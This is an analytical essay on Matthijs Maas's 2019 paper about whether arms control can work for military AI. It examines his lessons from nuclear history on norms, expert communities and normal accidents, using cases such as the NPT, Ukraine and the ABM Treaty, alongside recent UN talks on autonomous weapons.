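# Matthijs Maas's three lessons from nuclear weapons for military AI arms control

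## What the paper asks, how it compares AI with nuclear weapons, and how it has been cited

Military AI is artificial intelligence that armed forces use, from software that schedules repairs or sorts intelligence to autonomous weapons and systems that advise commanders. Arms control is the set of limits, agreed or tacit, that states accept on developing, holding, deploying or using a weapon. Matthijs Maas (2019), in *How viable is international arms control for military artificial intelligence?*, asked whether limits of that kind could work for military AI, and went to the history of nuclear weapons for an answer. He was then a doctoral fellow in law at the University of Copenhagen and an affiliate of the Center for the Governance of AI in Oxford. The article appeared in the journal *Contemporary Security Policy*. Maas drew three lessons:

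1. A norm that states have anchored in treaties, organisations and domestic practice can counter or slow the spread of a weapon.
2. An organised "epistemic community", a network of recognised experts who share causal beliefs, tests of validity and a policy aim, can bring about arms control.
3. Many military uses of AI will remain prone to "normal accidents", which arise when small faults interact in a complex system with no slack to stop them, so assurances of "meaningful human control" are largely inadequate.

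The lessons on norms and experts are claims about what can happen, so one well-documented case is enough to support each. The lesson on accidents is a forecast about many systems, most of which did not exist in 2019, so it relies on the sociologist Charles Perrow's theory of why accidents are to be expected in certain kinds of system.

Maas had published the lessons on norms and experts a year earlier in *Two Lessons from Nuclear Arms Control* (Maas, 2018), a ten-page paper in the proceedings of a conference on robots and philosophy. He disputed two beliefs that he found implicit in many debates: that AI arms races are inevitable, and that states will ignore any call for governance that conflicts with what they see as their interests. He answered the first by arguing that states can slow, channel or even avert horizontal proliferation, the spread of a weapon to states that did not have it.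 He answered the second by arguing that small groups of experts, properly mobilised, can curb vertical proliferation, the growth or improvement of arsenals that states already hold.

Both beliefs are so sweeping that they are fairly easy to refute with one example of a race that never started or a government that listened. Milder versions may still be true, such as the claim that powerful states usually ignore such calls. The United Nations talks on autonomous weapons, which began in 2014, give that claim some support. In *Architecture Without an Architect* (2026), a review of Maas's later work, the legal scholar Simon Chesterman observes that the more able states are to deploy such weapons, the less willing they have tended to be to accept even non-binding commitments.

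The 2019 article added the lesson on accidents, which Maas had discussed separately in a 2018 conference paper on "normal AI accidents". The lessons on norms and experts give reason for hope about arms control, but the lesson on accidents casts doubt on one of its most popular proposals, the requirement that humans keep informed and effective control over the use of force, because accidents would still happen even if a treaty secured that requirement.

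### What arms control aims at, and what counts as an arms race

Maas wrote of efforts to "prevent, channel, or contain" the militarisation of AI, and nuclear treaties offer an example of each aim. The 1967 Outer Space Treaty sought to prevent the placing of nuclear weapons in orbit by banning it. The 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty channelled nuclear testing by allowing it only underground. New START contained the existing US and Russian arsenals by capping deployed strategic warheads, until it expired in February 2026. By this standard, a regime for military AI could succeed even if armies kept using a great deal of AI.

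In *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, Fujimoto and Benz (2026) draw on the economist Thomas Schelling to explain why adversaries might agree to arms control. Schelling treated war as a game in which one side's loss need not be the other's gain. Two enemies may both be better off without a weapon that tempts each to strike first.

An arms race is a competitive build-up in which each side arms because the other does. That causal link is hard to establish, even with decades of hindsight. In *Infrequently asked questions about my new book 'Architectures of Global AI Governance'*, Maas mentions a footnote on whether the Soviet hydrogen bomb would have gone ahead without the American one, since the Soviet programme appears to have rested on its own breakthroughs. Many scholars look at spending instead. In *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory*, Scharre (2021)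 puts the growth of military spending in an arms race at more than 10 percent a year, and sometimes at 20 to 25 percent, though other scholars set different thresholds or none. He judged that military AI spending clearly fell short. His judgment is weak evidence about the present, because he made it before Anduril partnered with OpenAI, and Lockheed Martin with Meta, to build military applications on frontier models.

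In the opening pages of his article, Maas argues against calling the whole contest over AI an arms race, because AI is a general-purpose technology, like electricity, and most of what countries compete over is not a weapon. If one country's firms build a better translation service, its rival loses some business and has no new reason to arm. But if the country builds a swarm of autonomous drones, the rival's generals have to plan against it. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025), a review of 43 works that draw on nuclear history for lessons about AI, finds broad agreement that the competition as a whole is not an arms race but could include one in military applications.

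The distinction matters in practice because a treaty on a particular military use might have a clear object, unlike a treaty against "AI". Scharre and Lamberth, writing for the Washington think tank CNAS (2022), compared historical attempts at arms control and proposed narrow limits on specific capabilities, ones that both sides want and can check.

### What the two technologies share and where they differ

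Authors who compare AI with nuclear weapons, including Maas, usually note that both came out of scientific breakthroughs, promise strategic advantage, and are dual-use, with civilian as well as military applications. Many add the scale of the possible harm. These parallels are real but loose. They explain why governments care about AI and why rivals distrust each other over it, but they are little help in judging whether control would work, where the differences between the technologies matter more.

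One difference is that governments led the development of nuclear weapons, whereas private companies drive AI, a contrast that Fujimoto and Benz take from Henry Kissinger and Graham Allison. The consequences were visible in early 2026, when the US Department of Defense and the AI company Anthropic fell out in public. Chesterman recounts that Anthropic's chief executive had asked that its Claude model not be used for lethal decisions or mass domestic surveillance. A warhead contractor in 1960 probably could not have set such terms. A treaty between states therefore covers only some of the people whose decisions matter, and the rest answer to shareholders as well as governments.

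Kissinger and Allison also contrasted the large physical infrastructure behind nuclear weapons with AI, which they placed in small laboratories and computing clusters. That contrast has weakened considerably for frontier AI. Chesterman describes chips, cloud computing and model development as chokepoints controlled by a few firms in a few jurisdictions, and US export controls on advanced chips have shown that a government can use such chokepoints to restrict access. The contrast holds better for the small models that guide cheap drones, which don't need giant data centres. Military AI includes both kinds of system, so no single statement about how much physical infrastructure it needs will be true of all of it.

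Nuclear arsenals evolved over decades, so negotiators could spend years on an agreement without the weapon changing in the meantime. AI capabilities, by contrast, evolve very quickly and are hard to measure, as Kritski and Almeida (2026) stress in *Why Fear Matters in Governing Military AI*. AI has also had no equivalent of Hiroshima. Several works in Hatz's review point out that the bomb's use in 1945 gave governments a shared picture of the danger, which they still lack for AI.

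### The verification problem

Verification, the means by which parties check that others are keeping an agreement, is the difference between AI and nuclear weapons that bears most directly on arms control. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, counts over 50 years of international practice in nuclear verification and more than a dozen agreements that require it. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, for example, banned the Soviet SS-20 but not the SS-25, which looked the same from outside. Their warheads gave off different neutron radiation, so inspectors could tell the missiles apart with a radiation detector, without dismantling anything.

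No comparable detector exists for software. The same computer can run a supply schedule and then a targeting program, and an update can change what a weapon does after inspectors leave. According to Fujimoto and Benz, methods for reverse-engineering neural networks are not yet mature enough for experts on all sides to accept the results as conclusive. A state that opened its systems to inspection would also show a rival where they are weak. Arms control has long faced this problem, but it is worse with software because an inspector could copy the secret file.

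Maas discussed the difficulty early in his article, and Hatz cites him for it. Researchers have since disagreed about how serious it is. Baker thinks that verification for AI could be reduced to a level of difficulty that nuclear negotiators have handled, provided that states check hardware such as chips and develop the methods in time. Inspectors would treat advanced chips somewhat as they treat enriched uranium. Advocates of this approach concede that it is limited because chips give off no radiation and because, once someone releases a trained model's weights (the numbers that encode what it has learned), copies can travel anywhere without a chip crossing a border. Nuclear proliferation has no real equivalent to this copying, which also blurs the line between horizontal and vertical proliferation, since an update that improves one state's arsenal may equip another's if it leaks.

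The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 may be the closer precedent on this point. Fujimoto and Benz note that private industry, widely available research skills and dual-use technology have left that treaty without a formal verification regime despite decades of negotiation. All three conditions hold for AI. Fujimoto and Benz still prefer the nuclear comparison, partly because nuclear weapons have the longest record of agreements between hostile superpowers and partly because AI researchers already have intuitions about deterrence. The long record is a good reason, but the researchers' intuitions only make the comparison easier to explain to them and have no bearing on whether it holds.

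Hatz places Maas with authors who turn to norms, transparency and expert communities to support agreements that nobody can fully verify.

### Whether the lessons transfer

Critics of the nuclear comparison say that AI and nuclear weapons differ too much for any lessons to transfer. McNamara's (2024) briefing for the Finnish Institute of International Affairs, *Nuclear Arms Control Policies and Safety in Artificial Intelligence*, raises this doubt in its subtitle, "Transferable Lessons or False Equivalence?" Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) argues that traditional arms control is poorly suited to the most advanced AI systems, and proposes new models such as an "AI cartel" that would separate military from civilian applications.

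Hatz replies that an analogy can be useful without close similarity. She finds authors using nuclear history in three ways. First, they borrow concepts from it, such as deterrence and stability, to describe a rivalry and to say exactly how it differs from the Cold War. Second, they draw warnings from it. The Baruch Plan, the American proposal of 1946 for international control of atomic energy, failed in part because the Soviet Union saw it as a way to lock in American dominance, and an AI agreement that froze one country's lead would probably meet the same response. Third, they use it to widen the range of proposals that people are prepared to discuss, because governments once seriously considered handing the most dangerous nuclear activities to an international body.

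This is a persuasive defence of studying the nuclear record but a weaker defence of Maas. In his lessons on norms and experts, he claims that something worked and could work again, which does require the two cases to be alike in whatever made it work. Hatz's sample also leans towards people who find the comparison useful, since she included only works that set out to learn from the nuclear case.

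The lesson on norms probably depends most on AI resembling nuclear weapons. If states held back from nuclear weapons because they feared condemnation or found safety in alliances, the same motives could lead them to hold back from some military AI. But if the reason was that fissile material is scarce and hard to produce in secret, the lesson applies at best to advanced chips, and hardly at all to cheap autonomous drones.

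The lesson on experts applies to AI only if the political conditions are similar to those of nuclear arms control, while similarity between the technologies matters less. Governments must be unsure how a new weapon will affect their own security, experts must broadly agree about the danger, and the experts must have a way to reach those governments, as was the case when the United States and the Soviet Union negotiated their 1972 treaty on missile defences. AI experts disagree more about the risks than nuclear experts did, and many of the best informed work for the companies that sell the systems.

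The lesson on accidents depends on military AI and nuclear weapons having a similar structure, with many interacting parts and too little time to step in when one of them fails. The theory applies whether the system controls a warhead or a drone, so the objection that AI is too unlike nuclear weapons does little to weaken this lesson. AI's speed and opacity may even strengthen it.

### Citations, and the 2025 book

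Scopus, a large index of scholarly publications, counts 58 works that cite Maas's article, according to the University of Copenhagen's page on it. The few examined here make limited use of his lessons. Hatz cites him by page for the points that AI competition as a whole is not an arms race (pages 286 to 287), that AI and nuclear weapons have features in common (288), and that verification is hard (289 to 290). These references are all to the first six pages of the article, which runs from page 285 to page 311. Hatz covers the lessons on norms and experts in a single sentence, which cites Maas alongside two other works, and does not mention the lesson on accidents. Elsewhere in security studies, the article is cited in a long footnote alongside RAND reports on AI and nuclear war.

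Fujimoto and Benz, who do not cite Maas, also recommend epistemic communities as a way for adversaries to cooperate on military AI, and suggest that AI models might take part in them. They take the concept from the political scientists Emanuel Adler and Peter Haas, whose 1992 papers Maas also cites.

Maas continued this work in *Architectures of Global AI Governance*, an open-access book of more than 600 pages that grew out of his doctoral thesis and was published by Oxford University Press in 2025. The book covers three areas: military AI, civilian uses and the most advanced systems. Maas again draws on the nuclear comparison and the lesson on experts. He includes among the book's questions what prospects an expert-led community has of "midwifing" arms control agreements for military AI.

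The book develops other parts of the argument further than the 2019 abstract does. According to Chesterman, it sorts military applications by how easy or hard they are to regulate. In it, Maas is sceptical of bans on AI techniques, because the techniques are dual-use or do not match any identifiable harm, and he prefers to start from capabilities. He thinks red lines have a better record, and that one against AI in nuclear command and control is gaining support. He also accepts that experts may have to work through small, informal groups of like-minded states, even if this leaves the rules more fragmented.

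Chesterman objects that this takes time the world may not have, and that the book barely discusses the shift of power from governments to companies. Rayón-Viña (2026), in *A Review of Matthijs M. Maas' Book, Architectures of Global AI Governance*, criticizes Maas for relying on expert communities to carry knowledge to regulators without exploring in detail how to build that capacity or who would pay for the work and oversee it.

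## First lesson: norms and institutions can slow the spread of weapons

Maas argues that norm institutionalisation "can counter or slow proliferation". The argument for this, with evidence from works that he cites, has five steps:

1. Many states could have built nuclear weapons.
2. Far fewer did so than governments and experts forecast.
3. Some states held back despite serious threats, so security needs alone do not explain the restraint.
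4. Norms, and the institutions that anchor them, explain part of it.
5. The spread of military AI is therefore not inevitable either.

The nuclear record supports the claims about ability and forecasts fairly clearly. It is harder to say how much norms explain the limited spread of nuclear weapons, and whether any of this applies to AI.

### The forecasts and the outcome

In February 1963 the US defence secretary, Robert McNamara, sent President Kennedy a memorandum on how far nuclear weapons might spread. The United States, the Soviet Union, Britain and France already had them. McNamara listed eight more states that would probably be able to build them within ten years: Canada, China, India, Israel, Italy, Japan, Sweden and West Germany. A month later Kennedy warned at a press conference that a president in the 1970s might face a world with 15, 20 or 25 nuclear powers.

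Nine states have nuclear weapons today, five of which acquired them after McNamara made his list. China, Israel and India were on the list, while Pakistan and North Korea were not. The other five countries on the list never built a bomb, though they had the industry and the scientists to do it. Pakistan and North Korea were much poorer but built one, so a state's determination seems to have mattered at least as much as its means.

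Many governments also started work on nuclear weapons and then stopped. In a 2010 study that Maas cites, Harald Müller and Andreas Schmidt examined why states give up nuclear weapons activities, which can include early research as well as finished bombs. Sweden, Switzerland, Australia, Yugoslavia, Egypt, Argentina, Brazil, South Korea, Taiwan and Libya all gave up activities of some kind. These ten alone outnumber the nine states that hold nuclear weapons today. South Africa went furthest, building six bombs and then dismantling them.

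However, the gap between forecast and outcome doesn't measure what norms achieved, because the forecasts may have been too gloomy, which would leave less restraint to explain. Kennedy wanted a test ban and had reason to stress the danger. Benoît Pelopidas argued in a 2011 article, which Maas also cites, that proliferation experts have kept up a biased reading of this history.

### Three models, and the case of Ukraine

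In *Why Do States Build Nuclear Weapons?* (1996), which Maas also cites, the political scientist Scott Sagan described three models of why states build or renounce nuclear weapons. In the security model, a state builds the bomb when it faces a military threat it cannot counter any other way. In the domestic politics model, the bomb serves people inside the state, such as scientists who want a budget or politicians who want votes. In the norms model, the bomb is a symbol, and leaders build or renounce it according to what they think a modern, respectable state does.

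Ukraine is a good test because the three models imply different outcomes. When the Soviet Union broke up in 1991, about 1,900 strategic warheads were on Ukrainian soil, the third-largest arsenal in the world. Russia, a much stronger, nuclear-armed neighbour, had claims on Ukraine's territory. The security model implies that Ukraine would keep the weapons, and the political scientist John Mearsheimer argued in 1993 that it should. Instead, Ukraine joined the 1968 treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons (the NPT) in 1994 and sent the last warheads to Russia in 1996.

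A defender of the security model can answer that Ukraine never really had a deterrent, because Moscow held the launch codes. Taking control of the weapons would have taken time and money, and might have provoked the attack they were meant to deter. In the Budapest Memorandum of December 1994, Russia, the United States and Britain also pledged to respect Ukraine's borders in return for its giving up the weapons.

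Domestic politics also favored disarmament. The Chernobyl disaster of 1986 had turned many Ukrainians against anything nuclear, the economy was collapsing, and Western aid depended on disarmament. Ukraine also had no weapons establishment of its own with jobs and budgets to protect.

The norms model best explains the timing. Ukraine's parliament promised in its 1990 declaration of sovereignty not to accept, produce or acquire nuclear weapons, before anyone had offered aid or assurances in exchange. Sagan contrasted Ukraine with France, which had built its bomb when having one marked a great power. By the 1990s, the NPT had made renouncing nuclear weapons the way for a new state to show that it was respectable. But Ukraine's parliament wavered in 1992 and 1993, and agreed to give up the weapons only after the United States and Russia improved the terms. The norm probably led Ukraine to favor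 renunciation, and bargaining then secured its agreement.

Russia seized Crimea from Ukraine in 2014 and invaded the rest of the country in 2022. A government asked today to give up its nuclear weapons, as Ukraine was, would surely demand more in return or refuse.

### Did the NPT make the difference?

The NPT is the main institution behind the norm. It allows nuclear weapons only to the five states that had tested one before 1967, and every other member promises not to acquire them. *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, notes that no country has produced nuclear weapons while subject to the treaty and its inspections. In the treaty's first 50 years, only North Korea withdrew.

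That record may not show that the treaty worked, because the states that joined may be the ones that never wanted the bomb. Sweden, for example, had largely dropped its weapon plans by the time it signed in 1968, so the treaty can hardly explain that decision. CSIS's *Statistically Identifying the NPT's Effect on Nuclear Proliferation* explains why this selection problem is hard to solve. Some governments join because they have no nuclear ambitions and lose nothing by it. Others have ambitions but join under pressure from allies or to get civilian nuclear technology, and inspectors then get in their way. A government may also inherit a membership it regrets, and stay in because expelling the inspectors would expose its plans. All of them have reason to claim that they never wanted the bomb, so researchers cannot simply sort them by motive.

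Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu tried to get around the problem in *Do Arms Control Treaties Work?* (2016), which Maas cites. They used country characteristics to estimate how likely each state was to ratify the NPT in a given year. They then matched pairs of "country-years" (one country in one year) that looked very similar in their model, except that one country had joined the treaty and the other had not. In this matched sample, they estimated that non-members had a 6.65% chance of pursuing nuclear weapons in a given year, compared with 1.14% for members.

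CSIS calls this the most credible statistical answer so far, though not a conclusive one. Matching can account only for what researchers can observe, and governments hide their nuclear intentions. The estimate overstates the treaty's effect if states that had privately resolved never to build the bomb were more likely to join, and understates it if states with secret ambitions joined as cover, as Iraq and Libya arguably did. Fuhrmann and Lupu calculated that hidden factors would have to be quite large to reverse their finding. Of 13 earlier quantitative studies that they reviewed, six linked the treaty to less proliferation and seven found mixed results or no significant relationship. Since few states have ever built the bomb and most kept their programmes secret, recoding a handful of cases can change a study's result. The NPT probably reduced proliferation, but the evidence does not firmly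 support a sixfold reduction.

### Alliances, coercion and scarce material

Alliances are one rival explanation of restraint. Japan, West Germany and Italy were all on McNamara's list, and all had an American guarantee that made a bomb of their own less necessary. Coercion is another. The United States pressed South Korea and Taiwan, which depended on it for protection, to end their programmes in the 1970s, and Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981. The third is the difficulty and expense of making the highly enriched uranium or plutonium that a bomb needs.

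None of these explains every case. Japan has tonnes of separated plutonium but no bomb, so scarcity of material cannot explain its restraint. Argentina and Brazil could both enrich uranium, and neither had an American nuclear guarantee like Japan's. They ended their rivalry in 1991, before either had joined the NPT, by setting up a joint agency to inspect each other's nuclear sites. An institution seems to have restrained them, but both countries had also recently replaced military rulers with civilian ones, so the domestic politics model could also explain the change.

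Norms and coercion also worked together, because the NPT needed pressure to become effective. Asterisk's *The puzzle of non proliferation* compares the early treaty to a white picket fence, "more signal than barrier", and describes states that kept adding to their nuclear capabilities without building a weapon. After India tested a nuclear device in 1974, the United States and Canada threatened to withhold nuclear technology and materials from states that had not ratified. Henry Kissinger, then US secretary of state, had privately advised Japan not to ratify, to keep China guessing about Japan's intentions, but now reversed that advice. The treaty set a clear standard that suppliers could demand of their customers, who had a reason to meet it because the suppliers controlled the technology and materials.

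This combination is hard to reproduce for military AI. Suppliers of advanced chips have some leverage, but software has no clear equivalent of fissile material. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* argues that the nuclear comparison therefore makes people too hopeful about controlling the spread of AI models. The NPT also had a visible line between having the bomb and not having it, since a test explosion is hard to hide. A drone that helps its operator aim can become one that picks its own targets without any such visible event.

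### Restraint among the many, build-up among the few

The non-proliferation record is about states that had no nuclear weapons. The combined arsenals of those that did kept growing after the NPT opened for signature in 1968. The world had fewer than 40,000 nuclear warheads that year and more than 60,000 by 1986. Nearly all of them were American or Soviet, even though both governments had promised in the treaty to negotiate an early end to the arms race. So the record shows that most states can stay out of an arms race, but not that the leading states can avoid one. This seriously limits the lesson for military AI, where much of the worry is about the United States and China.

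The superpowers also had a selfish reason to support the NPT. The scholar Hedley Bull observed at the time that the arms control agreements of the 1960s and early 1970s served the superpowers' joint interest in preserving the existing distribution of power. A great power can support a norm that restrains other states much more easily than one that restrains its own forces.

Maas can reply that he claims only that norms can "counter or slow" proliferation, and that slowing it matters a good deal. Nine nuclear-armed states form 36 pairs that could stumble into a nuclear crisis, whereas the 25 that Kennedy feared would form 300. Delay also gives governments time to build safeguards and to learn how a weapon behaves before many armies depend on it. Channelling could help even leaders who go on competing, since they might agree to keep AI out of nuclear launch decisions while using it freely in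 logistics. This reply preserves the lesson but makes it more modest. It supports hope for fewer or safer military uses of AI, but little hope of stopping the strongest powers from building what they want.

### The UN talks on autonomous weapons

The most developed attempt to institutionalise a norm for military AI is the UN process on autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty with 128 member states. According to a United Nations transcript, the convention's expert group adopted the final report on its 2024 to 2026 work by consensus on 4 September 2026. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama then proposed formal negotiations. Løvold (2026), in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*, reported that these seven countries wanted a draft protocol in 2027, and that the Peruvian diplomat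 Elmer Schialer proposed a slower timetable ending in 2028. On 29 October, 163 countries voted for a UN resolution supporting international controls.

The CCW's review conference met in Geneva from 16 to 20 November, and negotiators reached a deal at 4:30 the following morning. They agreed to "elaborate" an instrument and to have experts report back in 2028, but left open whether it would be binding. According to *'You cannot hold a machine accountable'* (Stanciuc, 2026), Russia blocked formal negotiations all week, and the United States proposed five more years of talks on optional guidelines. EU diplomats said that Britain, South Korea, Japan, Turkey and Israel also resisted binding rules. The Pentagon had set up an Autonomous Warfare Command a month earlier.

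ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), an Associated Press report, quotes the UN disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, calling the outcome a "significant achievement" but conceding that the glass might be half empty. Her optimism has some basis, since the NPT also began with a UN resolution, which Ireland sponsored in 1961, and took seven years to become a treaty. But by then both superpowers wanted the NPT, whereas several of the states best able to build autonomous weapons are resisting a treaty on them, and each can veto it because the CCW decides by consensus.

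*Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence* (2023) helps to explain the resistance by tracing a country's desire for arms control to how it weighs a weapon's military value against its horribleness, which can include its inhumane, indiscriminate or destabilising effects. After years of drone warfare in Ukraine, generals can easily see the military value of autonomy. Its horrors are still mostly a forecast. Activists told the Associated Press that drones able to strike on their own had been used in a few conflicts but not yet widely rolled out. This limited use may make it a good moment for a norm, since fewer armies depend on the weapons now than will later, but it also gives the public less to be horrified by.

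One way around the veto is to negotiate a treaty outside the CCW. Uppsala University (2026) recommends the approach used in Oslo to produce the 2008 convention against cluster munitions, where willing states set a deadline, allowed voting and included civil society. Its researchers accept that such a treaty would not immediately bind the largest military powers, but they expect its standards to spread, as they think the cluster munitions norm did by imposing "real reputational costs" on users. That norm's recent record is mixed at best. It did not stop the United States, which never joined the convention, from sending cluster munitions to Ukraine in 2023, or Lithuania from leaving the convention in 2025, though the stigma made both decisions controversial.

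### Declarations, summits and US-China statements

Governments have made several other commitments on military AI, none of them binding. In 2023 the United States launched a Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which more than 50 states have endorsed, though not China or Russia. Endorsers promise, among other things, to test their systems properly and to be able to switch off any that behave in unintended ways. An early draft included a commitment to human control over nuclear weapons, but the United States removed that commitment before other states signed up.

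The summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) have lost support from the major powers. The United States and China both endorsed the call to action at the first summit, in The Hague in 2023. China declined to endorse the Seoul document in 2024. At A Coruña in Spain in February 2026, only 35 of 85 participating countries signed, and neither the United States nor China did.

Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed in Lima in November 2024 that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen in November 2026. The Chinese government said afterwards that the two countries should keep AI "always under human control", as Catherine Thorbecke reported in *The AI arms race has a new front* (December 2026). The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the leaders had agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made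 with AI. But Voice of America reported that month that no written statement from the talks contained such an agreement.

Very little of this is institutionalised by Maas's standard. The CCW has a treaty, regular meetings and a mandate until 2028, so states have institutionalised the discussion of autonomous weapons but not a rule about them. REAIM is a series of meetings that produce non-binding documents. The Political Declaration could shape domestic practice if armies wrote it into their procedures, but no outside body checks whether they do. The US-China statements are the weakest in form, because a later leader can drop them without any formal withdrawal. They are perhaps the most important politically, since they come from the two states whose restraint would matter most.

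### The erosion of nuclear limits

Even a well-established limit can lapse, as New START's cap of 1,550 deployed strategic warheads on each side did in February 2026. Russia had already suspended its participation in 2023. President Putin offered to keep to the central limits for another year. The Arms Control Association's *Multilateral Arms Control after New START* reports that President Trump did not take up the proposal and said he would seek a wider agreement that included China, which is expanding its arsenal. The NPT's 2026 review conference then failed, as those of 2015 and 2022 had.

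The NPT is still in force. Its members agreed in 1995 to extend it indefinitely, so it can survive a failed conference, whereas both governments had to replace New START before a fixed date. Negotiators of an agreement on military AI would have to choose between these designs. A fixed term would let them revise the rules as the technology changed, but it would also give every party a date on which it could let the limits expire.

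## Second lesson: organised experts can bring about arms control

Norms have mostly restrained states that had no nuclear weapons, so they do little to explain why the two superpowers limited their own forces. Maas gives part of the credit to experts, arguing that organised "epistemic communities" can "effectively catalyze arms control". He drew on Emanuel Adler's *The emergence of cooperation* (1992) for this argument, as he mentioned in a forum comment on that article. Adler's article examines the 1972 US-Soviet treaty limiting defences against ballistic missiles (the ABM Treaty).

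The argument starts with a government that may not know whether building or limiting a new weapon would make its country safer. Experts who agree on how the weapon works can advise the government, and may change its view of its own interests. If experts in a rival country reach the same view, both governments may come to want the same limit. If experts had this effect on missile defence policy, they could also have it on military AI policy.

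### What makes experts an epistemic community

Peter Haas (1992), in his *Introduction* to a journal issue on such groups, defined an epistemic community as a network of professionals with recognised expertise and an authoritative claim to knowledge that policymakers need. Its members may come from different disciplines, but they share four things:

1. values that give them a reason to act;
2. beliefs about what causes the problem and what various policies would do about it;
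3. tests of validity, meaning agreed ways to tell good evidence from bad;
4. a common policy aim.

An interest group also has a policy aim, but it is based on what the members stand to gain. A missile manufacturers' association, for example, will still want contracts after a failed test. A social movement has values and a policy aim, but anyone can join, whatever they know. A profession has training and ways of testing whether claims are valid, but no common policy. Physicists, for example, worked on both sides of the missile defence debate.

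Cross (2013), in *Rethinking Epistemic Communities Twenty Years Later*, criticises the common assumption that only scientists and technicians can form an epistemic community. This matters for military AI because an engineer who knows how a targeting model fails may still need an officer to explain what a tired commander will do with its output.

The 116 founders of robotics and AI companies who signed the August 2017 open letter against autonomous weapons only partly fit the definition of an epistemic community. They warned the United Nations of a "third revolution in warfare" and asked governments to find a way to protect people from it. They had recognised expertise, clearly shared a value, and made a causal claim, that the weapons would let wars grow larger and move faster than humans can follow. But the founder of a robotics company can judge whether a drone will recognise a tank and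 has no special expertise on whether fast drones make war more likely. The signatories also proposed no particular rule. They were therefore closer to a social movement with expert members, though a smaller group of them could have become an epistemic community by working out which systems cause which dangers and what limits would help.

### Why a defence can make both sides less safe

The American experts' central idea was that defending a country against missiles could put it in more danger. Suppose that Red has 100 missiles with one warhead each, and thinks it must be able to land 100 warheads on Blue to deter an attack. Blue builds 60 interceptors. Red cannot be sure how well they work, so it assumes each will stop one warhead and builds 60 more missiles. If the interceptors stop only 30 warheads, 130 would land on Blue in a war, 30 more than if Blue had built no defence.

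The defence is dangerous even if Red builds no more missiles. If Red fires all 100 of its missiles first, the interceptors can stop at most 60, and at least 40 get through. But if Blue strikes first and destroys 70 missiles on the ground, Red has only 30 left to fire back, and the interceptors might stop them all. So the defence helps Blue most if Blue attacks first. Red knows this, so in a crisis it has a reason to fire before Blue destroys its missiles.

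Both halves of the argument depend on some missiles getting past the interceptors, and the first half also depends on Red being able to afford the extra missiles. The argument would fail if a shield were cheap and nearly perfect. Governments needed experts to make the argument because it depended on these technical judgments.

### How the idea reached the treaty

According to Adler, American experts developed the idea, their government selected it as a basis for negotiation, and it then spread to the Soviet Union. The work began in the 1950s among strategists and scientists at places such as the RAND Corporation, Harvard and MIT. RAND's studies of how easily a surprise attack could destroy American bombers had made the survival of retaliatory forces a central concern. Jerome Wiesner, an MIT engineer, directed the staff of a government study in 1957 and came away convinced that no feasible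 defence could protect Americans in a nuclear war.

In 1960 the journal *Daedalus* devoted a special issue to arms control. The expanded book version sold out its first printing of 20,000 copies, which was unheard of for such a specialised work. Many senior officers found the new theory odd because it seemed to imply that the United States should perhaps not aim at Soviet missiles, or defend its own cities even if it could.

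The experts then entered government. Wiesner became President Kennedy's science adviser in 1961, and several RAND strategists went to work for Robert McNamara, the defence secretary. McNamara came to describe the arms race as "an action-reaction phenomenon". In January 1967 he brought past and present science advisers to the White House, where they told President Johnson that a defence against a full Soviet attack would not work. Johnson was under pressure from Congress to build a defence system, and that September McNamara announced a limited one called Sentinel, designed to defend against a Chinese attack. In the same speech he argued against a larger system.

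Contact with Soviet scientists had begun earlier. The Pugwash conferences, named after the Canadian village where the first was held in 1957, brought together scientists from both blocs as individuals. At the meeting in Udaipur, India, in early 1964, the Americans Jack Ruina and Murray Gell-Mann presented a paper on missile defence and the arms race. A smaller Soviet-American group, organised by the Harvard chemist Paul Doty, met for ten years from 1965.

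Progress was slow. The Soviet Union paraded what looked like a missile defence system, Galosh, in November 1964. When McNamara put his case to the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, in June 1967, Kosygin reportedly replied that defence was moral and offence immoral. Yet formal talks began in 1969, and in May 1972 the two governments agreed to defend no more than two sites each, with up to 100 interceptors per site. They cut this to one site each in a 1974 protocol.

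### Would the treaty have happened anyway?

Cost, doubts about the technology and near parity might explain the treaty without the experts' influence. McNamara estimated that a heavy missile defence would cost about $40 billion. By around 1970 the Soviet Union had caught up in land-based missiles, so neither side had to sign as the weaker party. Adler himself notes that Soviet leaders were also motivated by a belief that the Americans were ahead in technology, and by a desire to secure parity in a treaty, improve relations with the West and free money for the civilian economy.

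These pressures can explain why neither side built much, but they less easily explain why two governments promised each other to leave most of their own cities undefended. Politicians also relied on experts to tell them the technology was doubtful. McNamara said in 1967 that money was not the problem and the United States would willingly pay several times $40 billion for a shield that worked.

That reply is stronger for the United States than for the Soviet Union. A Soviet leader who expected to lose a race in missile defence had good reason to sign, whether or not he thought defences were destabilising. The timing doesn't settle the matter, because scholars whom Adler cites disagree on whether Soviet military doctrine began to change in 1964 or only at the end of 1966. The experts' influence probably explains why the United States asked for limits on defence in particular, but it is less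 clear that it explains why the Soviet Union agreed.

*The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018) explains support for the ABM Treaty differently. It distinguishes three purposes of arms control (disarmament, stability and advantage) and argues that the treaty's supporters advanced all three without agreeing on which one mattered. Someone who wanted fewer weapons could support the treaty alongside someone who wanted to stop a Soviet lead. On this account, the experts on stability needed support from people with other goals more than they needed to persuade people of their own view.

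The experts were also divided. Herman Kahn, the best-known defender of missile defence, thought a partial shield was worth having because it could save many lives if deterrence failed. Donald Brennan, who had edited one of the founding books of arms control in 1961, sided with Kahn by the end of the 1960s. But Kahn complained that about 90 percent of the scientists who spoke in public on defence, or advised the government part-time, opposed the system. Adler describes the community as several factions with enough common ground to act together against their rivals, so it did not need unanimity.

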